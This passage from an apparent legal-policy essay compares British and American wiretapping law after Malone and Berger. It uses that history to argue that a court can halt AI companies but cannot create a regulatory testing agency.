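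Malone's case was probably already having an effect by then. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before the court did, had found a violation in December 1982, so ministers had reason to expect defeat. Gerald Kaufman, an opposition spokesman, said in Hansard (1985) that the government would not have felt obliged to legislate without Malone. Lord Harris, also in opposition, credited the vote in the Lords as well as both courts. The British record therefore supports the view that governments act when they are losing in court. It gives less support to Kerr's observation that judicial deference often leads to legislation, because Megarry deferred, openly asked for a statute and did not get one.

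The two rulings also help explain why the statutes differ. *Berger* gave American drafters a list of specific safeguards. The Strasbourg judges asked only for a clear law and did not decide whether Britain's safeguards were adequate. The British government could therefore keep ministers in charge of warrants and write its existing practice into the statute, although it also added a criminal offence, a complaints tribunal and a commissioner to review the system.

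The British Act covered the post and public telephone networks but not private networks, a gap that Congress had closed in US law in 1986. In *Halford v. United Kingdom* (1997), the Strasbourg court found another violation after police intercepted a senior officer's calls on a private office network. Parliament replaced the Act in 2000.

Two countries are still a small sample, and not every American lesson can be tested against Britain's experience. A British government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers could pass a statute within months once they wanted one. We can therefore learn little from Britain about how to break a deadlock like the one in Congress in the 1950s.

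The closest British parallel to AI today is the period just after Megarry's ruling, when no domestic constitutional rule forced the government to act. Megarry thought a judge might forbid tapping in general but could not supply the detailed safeguards for permitting it. "Various institutions or offices would have to be brought into being", he wrote, and only Parliament could create them. The judge in the Public Citizen suit has the same problem. A court can order five companies to stop, but it cannot set up an agency to test their models and decide when they may start again. Malone could turn to a court in Strasbourg, but the nonprofits have no outside court that could press Congress to create such an agency.
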